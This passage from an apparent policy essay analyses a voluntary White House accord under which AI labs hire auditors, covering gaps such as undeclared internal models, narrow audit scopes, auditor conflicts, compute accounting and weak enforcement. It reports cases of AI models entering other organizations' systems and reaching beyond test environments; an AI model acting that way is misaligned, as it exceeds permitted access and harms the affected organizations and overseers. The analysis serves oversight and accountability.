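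In December, the companies agreed to dates for meeting their commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the audits themselves.

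An auditor with this task could find that every declared control works and still not know about an undeclared model. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers don't require a company to account for its chip time or prove that its list of models is complete. In the terms of the earlier framework, the auditor would mainly check whether declared models follow the rules. The companies also appear to write most of the rules, since the January deadline is for internal standards. If a company intends its monitoring to cover only models it sells to the public, the monitoring could operate "as intended" while missing a more capable internal model.

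The company also hires the auditor, and the two can agree on a narrow scope. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warns that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An audit firm could assess controls that it helped to design. The criticism is sound, although Schellman sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them. The producing party's expert in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol has a similar conflict, but a special master oversees that expert's work.

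Outside evidence is more useful for detecting break-ins than secret training runs, which have no victim to report them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Mascellino notes that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A break-in may leave traces on the victim's computers, so an auditor could compare victims' accounts with the company's. A lawsuit can also produce evidence. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over one such incident, at the AI company Hugging Face. If that case reaches discovery, OpenAI will have to search its own files for the plaintiffs.

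Duball also reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". A company that deceives its auditor risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but the accord adds no penalty. An auditor who objects to a narrow scope can only refuse the work, whereas the Antitrust Division can delay a merger if it doubts a document search.

Still, an auditor inside an American company has an easier technical job than a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the difficulty in their plan comes from assuming that chip designers, manufacturers and cloud providers might all help the cheater. An auditor who trusts the chip maker can read the usage counters already built into the chips instead of relying on new sensors. Where a company rents its computing, the auditor can also compare the cloud provider's bills with the company's list of training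 runs, a basic form of compute accounting that would need no new technology. This would work less well at Google, which designs many of its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so the auditor would have to rely more on records Google controls.
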